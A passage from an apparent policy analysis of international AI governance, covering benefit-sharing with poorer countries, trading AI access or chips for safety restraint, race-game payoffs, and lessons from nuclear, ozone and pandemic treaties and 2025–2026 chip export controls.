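|---|---|---|---|
| American export packages | Yes, for buyers who can pay | Perhaps of the hardware, rarely of the models | Little |
| Gulf chip deals | Yes | Of the chips, subject to American rules | Some, because the buyers are rich and courted |
| Joint Statement | None directly | None | Little; signatories accept an American approach to regulation |
| Chinese open models | Yes, with enough compute | A copy that nobody can take back | None over the next model |
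| Chinese training | Indirectly | Skills | Little |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | None directly | None | A voice, but no power over developers |
| UN fund | Depends on money not yet raised | Possible | Possible, if recipients help run it |

None of these offers gives a poor country all three. Chinese open models probably help poor countries the most today, because a university in Ghana can keep and adapt one without anyone's permission, though it can't make the developer publish the next one.

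### Do markets and open models already do the job?

The strongest objection to benefit-sharing is that it may be unnecessary. By early 2025 people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's open models hundreds of millions of times, and most of the world could use the leading chatbots for free. Companies also want poorer customers. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. That August, OpenAI introduced a plan in India for about $5 a month.

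Prices have fallen so fast that older worries about cost look out of date. Dennis and colleagues calculated that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month, which was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. If the price of a given level of performance has since fallen 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the same service now costs a little over 10 cents, or about 0.1% of monthly GDP per person in Ethiopia. The market seems to make last year's AI cheap for almost everyone, while the newest models stay expensive because they use more computation on each task.

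A low price doesn't help people who are offline. In 2023 only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa used the internet, and one study found that 47% of city residents there had access, compared with 12% of rural residents. Companies also have little reason to build tools for small languages or for the crops and diseases of poor regions. And if AI takes over work that poor countries now export, cheap access won't replace the lost wages. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives similar reasons for doubting that the market is enough.

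The objection is therefore a good argument against broad subsidies for chatbots, which would mostly pay for something that is already happening. It is a much weaker argument against spending on electricity, connections and local applications. It barely weakens the case for sharing based on self-determination, because a country with cheap access to AI is still a customer that depends on its provider.

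### Four other difficulties

Sharing may be too costly for the people who would have to pay. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Companies may also abandon promises to share their profits. OpenAI once capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap to go to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it dropped the cap to attract investment, though the non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares. Supporters of the Windfall Clause want companies to commit early, while huge profits still seem unlikely. The OpenAI case suggests that such a promise also has to be legally binding and hard for the company to renegotiate once those profits look likely.

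Sharing can also make AI more dangerous, by giving more people the means to misuse it or by drawing more developers into a race. In Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's race model, a lagging state may start to compete once shared technology brings it close enough to win. But the danger depends heavily on what is shared. A supplier keeps control of a model when it sells access to it, but loses that control when it publishes the weights. Software that spots crop disease poses little danger however it is shared. This is a problem for poor countries, because the most dangerous things to share, weights and chips, also do the most for their independence.

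Rivalry between the leading countries limits what they will share. The American chip rule of November 2026 extends licence requirements to Malaysia and four other countries because US officials think chips sent there are unusually likely to be diverted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts companies headquartered in the United States if they report certain information, so an American firm can fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips without this licence, while a Malaysian firm has to apply for one. Malaysians may be able to use plenty of compute but own little of it. Rivalry can also help recipients, because Washington and Beijing each want other countries to adopt their technology, and a government with two possible suppliers can bargain.

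The fifth difficulty is coercion. A powerful state could restrict a technology that would have spread anyway, then present an offer to relax the restriction as generosity. It could also wait until a country's hospitals and tax offices rely on its models, then threaten to withdraw them. The November rule lists import restrictions and tighter chip controls as possible consequences for countries that tolerate evasion. Access can also end for reasons unrelated to the customer. In July 2026 Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution argued that an American embargo on Anthropic's latest models had damaged the administration's hopes of exporting AI.

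*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) argues that sharing on its present course will strengthen the United States and China more than anyone else. It suggests that countries with bargaining power, such as India with its enormous market, should demand better terms. That seems sound advice for India, but a small country has less to offer. Its best protection is probably to keep a working copy of an open model, even one a year out of date. Whether a supplier may fairly tie benefits to safety rules depends on what the recipient gives up.

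### The moral case

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They begin with two inventions, one kept secret and one shared. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births, then kept them secret for more than three generations. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let every other carmaker use the design for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments for their claim and don't expect any one of them to be enough on its own.

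One argument for sharing is based on human rights. If people have a right to health or education, they have some claim to a technology that becomes necessary for securing that right, or the best practical way to secure it. The claim is strong where needs are desperate but ends once basic needs are met. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also concede that AI may not yet be necessary for these rights in most cases.

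Another argument rests on beneficence, the duty to do good. Even people who reject demanding moral theories tend to agree that we should do something extraordinarily good when it requires little sacrifice. Frontier AI is very expensive to build, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the cost should be compared with the possible gain to humanity. They admit that some philosophers count the absolute cost instead. The argument is stronger for sharing finished models than for sharing chips, because one more download costs the developer almost nothing, while a chip given to one country is unavailable to everyone else.

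A third argument is based on luck. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times more likely to die before age five than one born in a rich country, and has done nothing to deserve it. If such inequality is unfair, those who control powerful technology have a reason to reduce it. Critics accept that the situation is bad but deny that anyone has a duty to remedy harm they didn't cause.

The argument from shared knowledge avoids that criticism because it is based on the claim that AI developers have taken something. They rely on centuries of mathematics, publicly funded research and text written by millions of people. AI companies gathered this material on an industrial scale and built products from it, so they are not covered by the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that people don't have to pay for a public benefit they merely receive. Of the five arguments, this is the most persuasive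 for AI. It is weaker on who should be paid, since a subsistence farmer may have contributed nothing to a model's training. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace each person's contribution, so the practical course is to share with everyone.

Their last argument concerns the world economy, whose rules on trade and natural resources often favour rich countries. They say that people who profit from unjust rules have a duty to help remedy the injustice, and that technology gives them an unusually effective way to do it.

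Opponents can answer that inventors deserve the rewards of their work, and that investors won't pay for the next breakthrough if they must give the last one away. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than others, and reject only the claim that the whole benefit belongs to them. They don't insist on any particular method of sharing, and would be content with ordinary sales if prices were low enough for everyone to benefit. A government could therefore accept their whole conclusion without agreeing to a fund or a gift of chips.

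Current policy also fits the moral case poorly. Under these arguments, people have a claim to the benefits, and poor people have the strongest claim, but the biggest transfers of chips have gone to companies and governments in some of the world's richest countries.

### What older sharing rules delivered

Wiaterek and Snoeij say that international benefit-sharing has had mixed results and has rarely reduced inequalities of power. The record of three regimes mostly supports this view, but one did better than the others.

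The World Health Organization's framework for pandemic influenza is the success so far. Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the WHO's laboratory network around the start of 2007, after learning that a foreign company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine. Indonesians probably could not have afforded the vaccine. In 2011 governments agreed that sharing viruses and sharing benefits were equally important. Companies that use the network together pay $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run in 2010. Vaccine makers that want samples also sign contracts with the WHO, choosing from a list of commitments that includes donating at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they make it.

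The companies have paid more than $200 million, much of it spent on laboratories and disease surveillance in developing countries, and have promised by contract to provide hundreds of millions of vaccine doses. No influenza pandemic has yet tested those promises. In the 2009 pandemic, before the framework existed, rich countries reserved most of the vaccine supply in advance, and donated doses began to reach poor countries only after the worst had passed in many places.

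The framework works largely because vaccine makers keep needing new samples, which the network can withhold. Developing countries have less of this leverage over AI companies, which have already copied most of the public web. They may have more leverage if they control things the companies still want, such as new data in local languages, sites for data centres and access to customers.

The deep seabed rules were far more ambitious. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea declared minerals on the international seabed "the common heritage of mankind" and created an authority to manage them. A mining company had to propose two sites and leave one for the authority, which could mine it through its own company, the Enterprise, or reserve it for developing countries. The convention could oblige miners to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms. The United States refused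 to sign, and most other industrial countries stayed out. In 1994 governments removed the compulsory technology transfer, the limits on production and the duty to finance the Enterprise. Most industrial countries then joined, but the United States did not.

By the end of 2025 no commercial mining had begun under the authority, so there was no mining revenue to share. Contractors had trained scientists from developing countries, which was useful but fell far short of the original plan. Nauru and Tonga sponsored exploration in some of the reserved areas, but the companies doing the work belonged to a Canadian firm. Similarly, an AI data centre reserved for a poor country could mainly benefit the foreign company that runs it.

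Under the Nagoya Protocol, which governments adopted in 2010, anyone who wants a country's plants, microbes or other genetic material for research must get the country's consent where required and agree with it on how to share the benefits. Each deal is a separate contract, which respects the provider's sovereignty but means that a small environment ministry has to negotiate with a large company and then find out years later whether a product used its sample. More than 140 parties have joined, and officials have issued thousands of permits. Providers have received only modest sums, partly because most samples never lead to a product.

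Digital copying made the problem worse, because a laboratory can download a genetic sequence from a public database without ever asking for the sample. In 2025 governments launched a fund under the parent treaty and asked large companies that profit from such data to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. Payment is voluntary, and very little arrived in the first months. A scheme to pay for AI training data would have the same weakness, since the provider has little to withhold once the data have been copied.

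The 2025 Pandemic Agreement tries to extend the influenza model to other pathogens. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as they produced them, at least half as donations and the rest at affordable prices. Governments left one annex to be negotiated later, which would set the terms on which countries share pathogens and companies gain access to them. They agreed that no country could sign the treaty until the World Health Assembly had adopted this annex. They aimed to finish it in May 2026, but at the start of that year they were still divided over whether every user of pathogen data should have to register and accept a contract. Many developing countries wanted this because they feared a repeat of what had happened with genetic sequences, while several richer ones worried that it would slow research.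 After the annex is adopted, the treaty would still need 60 ratifications to take effect.

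## Offering benefits in exchange for restraint

In a conditional exchange over AI, one government would offer benefits that another would get only if it accepted safety rules or limits. Similarly, under the WHO's influenza framework, a vaccine maker that wants virus samples has to promise something in return. Dennis and colleagues suggest that tying benefits to safety protocols could draw more countries into cooperation on AI.

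Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes an exchange that many countries could join. The United States and its allies would regulate frontier AI at home, keep the most dangerous systems from spreading, and share AI's benefits with countries that accepted the same commitments. Other proposals would offer benefits directly to a rival. For example, the United States might give China AI tools for finding software flaws or detecting new pathogens if China stopped its riskiest AI development and did not steal American model weights.

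Both kinds of exchange depend on four premises:

1. The recipient values the benefit more than what it gives up.
2. The giver can withhold the benefit from a country that refuses or cheats.
3. The benefit does not itself create the danger that the exchange should prevent.
4. Each side believes that the other will keep its promise.

### Testing the premises

A country that could not train a frontier model anyway gives up little by promising not to, so subsidised access to a foreign model might be enough to persuade it. But its promise is also of little value to the country offering access, unless it hosts large data centres or makes something that chip factories need. The countries whose restraint matters most would ask for much more. If China gave up frontier development in return for access to American models, its economy and perhaps its army would depend on a service that the United States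 could switch off. China would probably also want a share of the power, such as chips under its own control or a vote on when to release a new model, which the United States would find much harder to give.

Paying for restraint also rewards the governments that look most likely to cause trouble. One of them could start a frontier AI programme mainly to be paid to close it. A scheme like O'Keefe's, which offers benefits to every member, avoids much of this problem but costs more.

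Withholding a benefit matters less if another supplier offers the same thing. An American safety condition is weak if a country that rejects it can download a Chinese model that is a few months behind American ones. Conditions would work best if the United States and China set similar ones, which is unlikely while each wants other countries to adopt its technology.

Benefits also differ in how easily the giver can stop them and how much danger they create:

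| Benefit | Can the giver stop it later? | Could it help the recipient build frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Only future payments | Yes, if the recipient spends it on chips |
| Access to a hosted model | At once | Somewhat, through distillation and AI-written code |
| Finished products, such as medicines designed with AI | Only future supplies | Hardly |
| Weights of an older model | No | Somewhat |
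| Chips | Only future deliveries, unless the chips contain locks | Yes |
| A vote on releasing new models | Only by ending the arrangement | Only through what the voters learn |

Finished products, such as medicines, are the safest benefit to offer, but a government that wants its own AI industry is unlikely to give that up in exchange for them.

Some conditions are also fairer than others. A rule against helping people make biological weapons protects everyone and places little burden on an honest government, whereas a rule against buying Chinese chips mostly serves American companies. One reasonable standard is whether the government offering the benefits accepts the same rule at home. The United States would fail that standard if it demanded mandatory testing abroad, because its own testing scheme is voluntary.

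### Splitting the prize

A promise to share the prize could remove the incentive to race, even between governments that care only about themselves. In the earlier two-state example, with a catastrophe cost of 200, each government did better by racing whatever the other did. Suppose the winner must now give the loser 40 of its prize of 100.

| | Winner keeps everything | Winner hands over 40 |
|---|---|---|
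| Both restrain | 46 each | 46 each |
| One races | 60 for the racer, −20 for the other | 28 for the racer, 12 for the other |
| Both race | 10 each | 10 each |

Racing against a restrained rival still raises a government's chance of winning from 50% to 90%. But the difference between winning and losing has shrunk from 100 to 20, so the better odds add only 8, down from 40, while the extra risk of catastrophe still subtracts 26. If its rival holds back, the government therefore gets 46 by holding back too and 28 by racing. If its rival races, it gets 12 by holding back and 10 by racing. Restraint is better in both cases, so this is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

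A smaller transfer would do less. If the winner hands over $s$, the better odds from racing are worth

$$0.4\,(100 - 2s)$$

and the extra risk costs 26 if the rival restrains itself but only 10 if the rival races. A transfer above 17.5 therefore produces an assurance game, and one above 37.5 makes restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. The 40 in the example is only just enough. The example also treats the prize like money. If 70 of the 100 consisted of military superiority, which the winner could not hand over, the transfer could be at most 30, and each government would still race if it expected the other to.

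All this assumes that the winner pays. If each government sees a probability $q$ that any winner will pay, the expected transfer is $40q$. Restraint is the better choice in both cases only if $q$ is above about 94%. Between 44% and 94% the governments are in an assurance game, and below that they are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The promise also has to bind both sides. If a government trusts its rival to pay but intends to keep everything if it wins itself, it would get 30 by racing against a racing rival and 16 by holding back, so it would race.

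A government that is ahead gives up more. In the earlier example, mutual racing was worth 40 to the leader, which had an 80% chance of winning. If restraint would not change its odds, mutual restraint with the transfer is worth 52 to the leader, a gain of 12. The follower gains five times as much, going from −20 to 40. The more optimistic official in that example, who valued the race at 68, would hand over about 13 at most.

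### What could make the winner pay

The winner would owe the payment when the loser had the least power to demand it. A winner with a decisive military advantage would have little to fear from sanctions and might not need anyone's future cooperation. Its legislature could refuse to fund the payment. The two governments might also disagree about whether anyone had won, since one country's companies could pull ahead gradually. Any arrangement that binds the winner therefore has to be in place before either country wins.

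Each government could own shares in the other's leading AI companies and so automatically receive part of the profits. Iran's experience with Eurodif, a French uranium enrichment company, is discouraging. In the 1970s Iran lent about $1 billion for the plant and acquired an indirect 10% stake, with the right to buy a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution the two governments disputed the contract, and France refused to deliver. France finished repaying the loan with interest by the end of 1991, but Iran never received any enriched uranium. The host country of an AI company could similarly pay foreign shareholders but refuse them the technology, or it could freeze their shares.

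In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and releases it when both sides have done their part. In January 1981 the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England, in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money could leave the account only after Algeria certified that Iran had freed its 52 American hostages. Escrow works well for money that already exists, but a government cannot deposit a 40% share of future AI benefits.

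If two governments jointly owned a single frontier project and neither could run its models alone, neither could win separately and then break its promise to share the benefits. But a joint project would expose its secrets to more people. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco as a joint uranium enrichment company. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer at a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

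The hardware-based guarantees proposed for verification might also bind a winner. Aarne and Petrie discuss using them to protect the balance of power. In principle, a country's chips could be made to run only while it sets aside part of its compute for the other side. This would not depend on the winner's goodwill, but the winner might escape it by making new chips without the guarantee.

Small instalments seem more practical than a promise of a large final reward. A giver could deliver chips every three months in return for three months of inspected restraint, so neither side would lose much if the other stopped. The 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea used both approaches, offering yearly deliveries of fuel oil and, eventually, two power reactors in return for a freeze on North Korea's plutonium production. The freeze lasted about eight years. The reactors were far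 behind schedule in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the deal collapsed. Instalments would fail if one side gained a decisive lead between deliveries.

### Atoms for Peace and the nuclear bargain

In December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share atomic technology for medicine, farming and electricity. The programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, helped many countries obtain research reactors and training, and the IAEA opened in 1957 to promote and safeguard peaceful uses.

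The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 made this help part of a bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and committed the parties to the fullest possible exchange of the relevant equipment and knowledge. The countries with nuclear weapons also promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

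India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a benefit offered in exchange for restraint could help create the danger. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. India promised to use them peacefully, but the agreements did not require international inspection. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from the reactor and called the explosion peaceful. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate that treaty, and India denied breaking its earlier promises.

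Suppliers responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their exports. They agreed only in 1992 that a buyer without recognised nuclear weapons must accept inspection of all its nuclear facilities, and in 2008 they exempted India from that rule. The IAEA gave technical help to countries both inside and outside the NPT. The benefits were therefore less conditional in practice than the idea of a bargain suggests.

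Researchers disagree about whether help with civil nuclear programmes spread weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. The pattern held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists.

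Critics replied in 2010. One objection to findings that link civil nuclear help to weapons programs is that a government that already wants a bomb may seek civil help as cover, so its ambition may explain the agreements. Another is that the effect may depend on the kind of help. In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig separated sensitive assistance, such as bomb designs or plants that can make weapons-grade material, from ordinary civil cooperation. He found that sensitive assistance made countries more likely to acquire weapons and that ordinary cooperation had no clear effect.

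Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested the bargain more directly in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014). Using data on the IAEA's own technical cooperation, they found that countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to have weapons programmes. By contrast, Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. Miller suggested that such programmes attract foreign scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions.

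Only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons, so a few cases can change these results. The studies agree most on the danger of helping countries with enrichment and reprocessing, the steps that produce bomb material. They don't show that the bargain as a whole failed. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do, though American security guarantees to allies probably helped keep the number down.

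### The ozone bargain

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, developing countries that joined would have to give up cheap chemicals that they needed for refrigerators and air conditioning. Countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of these chemicals per person a year could delay their cuts by ten years. China and India still stayed out, arguing that rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer.

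In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra costs of switching to safer chemicals. Its budget for the first three years was $160 million, rising to $240 million if China and India joined, and both did. Donor and recipient countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it. The amended protocol stated that developing countries' ability to comply would depend on money and technology from richer ones. If a country could not comply because it lacked this help, it could notify the other parties, who then had to decide what to do. The country faced no non-compliance procedure in the meantime.

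The protocol also made staying outside expensive. Members stopped importing the main chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993. They later restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, which mattered to countries that exported appliances. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by proving it was making the same cuts.

The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has spent more than $4 billion. Every UN member had ratified the protocol by 2009, and the parties have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally targeted. The protocol did not stop all cheating. Scientists later traced new emissions of a banned chemical largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the discovery. The bargain had unusual advantages. Companies could develop substitutes at a bearable cost, and the United States expected to gain from cutting its own use even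 if other countries did nothing.

AI resembles the nuclear case more than the ozone case. Ambitious governments most want chips, model weights and training expertise, which a country also needs to build a dangerous model. In the ozone case, recipients wanted refrigeration, and substitute chemicals could provide it without doing the same damage. Nobody has yet built an AI model that offers nearly all the economic benefits of a frontier model without its dangerous abilities.

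The ozone model could still suit countries that have no plans to build frontier AI. A fund could pay for narrow tools and older models, and members could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside the agreement. Since a few companies make almost all these chips, the threat would be strong against most countries, but weakest against China, which has its own chipmakers.

### Chips and models as bargaining counters

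The United States came closest to offering a general exchange in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have divided the world into tiers for chip exports. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule aimed to give the most advanced American models and large chip clusters to countries willing to accept safety and security measures. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster noted that the chip restrictions of November 2026 formally removed most of it, including its controls on model weights.

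American sales of the H200 chip to China have conditions too, but none about how Chinese companies build or test AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Shipments to China can't exceed half of those to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must keep unauthorised people from using them remotely.

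Beijing then rationed the chips itself. In July 2026 companies had to tell Chinese officials how many they wanted and why, and the total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts cited by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought China wanted to ease a temporary shortage of chips for training while it pursued self-sufficiency. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, reported that only a "very small quantity" had arrived by then. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. The United States allowed each company perhaps 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

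American officials, by contrast, seem to have been in a hurry to allow sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, pressed staff to speed up approvals. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the third quarter, then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Sales that large show that Chinese companies valued the chips, but Washington could not get much restraint in exchange for a product that Beijing was limiting anyway. It would have to offer newer chips, which are more valuable to China but also more dangerous to sell.

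The November restrictions could give Washington a stronger bargaining tool, because they cover advanced chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The licence requirement applies above a threshold equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the rate used earlier, a cluster that size would need about 38 days for a training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP and more than ten years for one of $10^{26}$. Data centres that already sold more than this to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Washington could offer to approve some of those licences in return for, say, inspections of how the customers use the chips. It has not publicly offered this.

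So far the United States has traded its export controls for concessions other than restraint on AI. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms, while China suspended new controls on rare earths. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the American suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless extended. Trump also suggested that Lutnick might have delayed restrictions on Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Both cases show that export controls can be traded in these talks, and that a safety agreement would have to compete with minerals and tariffs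 for the same concessions.

China is developing leverage of its own. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would cover models containing restricted technology that are deployed abroad, but not access through apps, websites or APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Already public technology would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reported that the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data and from agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. China says the revision is routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

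The draft could give Beijing more control over future open models. Many poorer countries use open models, and Beijing can withhold one only before it is published. China's commerce ministry said the controls are partly meant to prevent the misuse of systems that autonomously write and modify malicious software. American officials have the same worry, so the two governments might both agree to stop companies from publishing the weights of models with that ability. Neither would have to offer the other much in return, because each would also be protecting itself.

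Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, makes it harder to offer access to a hosted model as a reward. If a customer can copy much of a model's ability through its answers, closing the account later takes back only part of the benefit. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and American officials have since made similar complaints about other Chinese companies. The technique is common, and the dispute is largely about using it without the developer's permission. China could offer to police distillation in return for wider access, but an American company would struggle to tell well-disguised distillation from heavy ordinary use.

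The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly it could withhold a model. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The company said the order did not specify the security concern. Less than three weeks later the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on standards and releases, and report malicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. This resembles a conditional exchange, but it was between a government and a domestic company. Foreign customers lost access and were given no conditions for regaining it.

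The European Commission warned that US export controls on Anthropic should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (Euronews, 2026) described alarm among American allies that month. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*, 2026). In October, Reiners wrote that the brief shutoff had strengthened Europe's desire for AI sovereignty (*Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, 2026).

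A giver can enforce a condition only if it can withhold the benefit, but doing so without warning gives recipients a reason to find another supplier. Anthropic received its order on a Friday afternoon and had taken the models offline by that night. A giver could reduce recipients' fear of a sudden cutoff by promising to end access only for listed safety violations and only after a fixed notice period.

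## Which governments need to take part

A government takes part fully in an agreement when it helps write the terms and accepts duties under them. Many governments do only one of these. For example, all 193 UN members could speak in Geneva in July 2026 without taking on any duty, and Malaysian data centres are subject to an American chip rule that Malaysia did not write.

To be effective, an agreement must include the governments whose refusal would let the danger continue. Its legitimacy depends on who had a say, because people affected by a rule need a good reason to accept it. A cap on frontier training doesn't require Barbados's consent, since no frontier developer works there, but Barbadians could suffer from an escaped model as much as anyone. ENSURED's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, a study of the Council of Europe convention, makes a similar distinction, assessing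 institutions on effectiveness and, separately, on democracy, meaning inclusiveness, transparency and accountability.

Legitimacy can also affect whether an agreement works. A government that had no say in a chip rule has less reason to spend money catching smugglers.

### When one missing country spoils the result

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each landowner builds a section of the sea wall, and the lowest section determines whether everyone floods. Smallpox eradication was a real case, because other countries had to keep vaccinating until the last outbreak ended in Somalia in 1977.

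Much of the danger from frontier AI is similar. Suppose five countries can build a catastrophically dangerous model. A careless country has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careful one has a 1% chance. If $k$ of the five are careful, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.99^{k} \times 0.90^{5-k}$$

If five countries can build a dangerous model, and each independently has a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it is careless and a 1% chance if it is careful, the chance of at least one disaster is 41% when none is careful, 29% when two are, 14% when four are and 5% when all five are. The last country to sign an agreement to be careful reduces the risk more than any of the others did, while a sixth country that can't build such a model doesn't reduce it at all. A limit on dangerous development therefore needs only the few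 countries that can build these models, but it needs all of them. More countries will have to take part as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. If fifteen more countries gained the ability and were careless, the chance of a disaster would rise to 80%, even with the original five still careful.

Other benefits of cooperation grow with each member. If ten governments share their reports of AI incidents, an eleventh gives everyone more to learn from, and if it stays out, the others miss only its reports. Common testing methods also become more useful as governments join, because companies don't have to repeat a test for each new member. Any two willing governments can start such a scheme, and they have no reason to wait for reluctant ones.

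A compute cap needs the consent of the countries that supply or host computing hardware, as well as those that build frontier models. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea supply chipmaking machines, chips and memory that nearly every large data centre depends on, and the Gulf states and Malaysia host data centres for foreign companies. In all, probably a dozen or so governments would need to agree.

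### Two powers

Supporters of direct US–China talks note that the two countries together have about 90% of the compute in the UN panel's total for the largest AI supercomputers. Two governments can also move quickly. China accepted the American proposal for an incident channel within the week, while a larger meeting might have needed that long to agree on an agenda.

The remaining 10% still matters if one careless country could do serious harm. The chips that the United States has approved for a single company in the Emirates would be enough for a frontier-sized training run. A cap agreed between two powers would need either the Emirates to join or the United States to control how its customers use the chips.

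Bilateral talks also leave other governments uninformed. Australia would not have learned about the breach of its Medicare portal through a channel between Washington and Beijing. And two leading powers could agree on terms that suit them at everyone else's expense, such as a ban on new frontier developers that exempts their own companies.

### Small groups

A small group of similar governments can share sensitive information and agree on details that would stall a larger meeting. At their June 2026 summit in Évian, the G7's leaders had lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. Their discussions on AI covered supply chains and incident sharing, and they called for AI systems suited to children's ages. But even a small group can overlook its own safety work. In May, the G7 governments had updated the Hiroshima AI Process, a framework for developers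 to report how they manage risks, yet Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention it.

The AI summits that began at Bletchley are larger, but the host chooses the guests and the theme. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France held an AI Action Summit, and India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to the United Nations, the Indian summit was the first in the global South. Changing hosts brought in more countries and moved the subject away from catastrophic risk. The summits had no secretariat to follow up on promises from one to the next.

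The network of AI institutes does narrower work. It can make test results comparable across borders, but it can't require a company to submit a model. Nine countries and the EU launched it in San Francisco in November 2024, with Kenya and Singapore among the members but not China. In early 2025 its members tested two models in ten languages, which no single institute could easily have done, and found that safeguards tended to be slightly weaker outside English. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and now describes its work as measurement, evaluation and science.

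Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, gained ten partners in June 2026, including the Netherlands, Germany and the EU. Taiwan endorsed its principles in a separate statement. The group nominally covers much of the chip supply chain, but its founding declaration is non-binding, so it does not commit members to refuse any particular sale.

### What older supplier groups achieved

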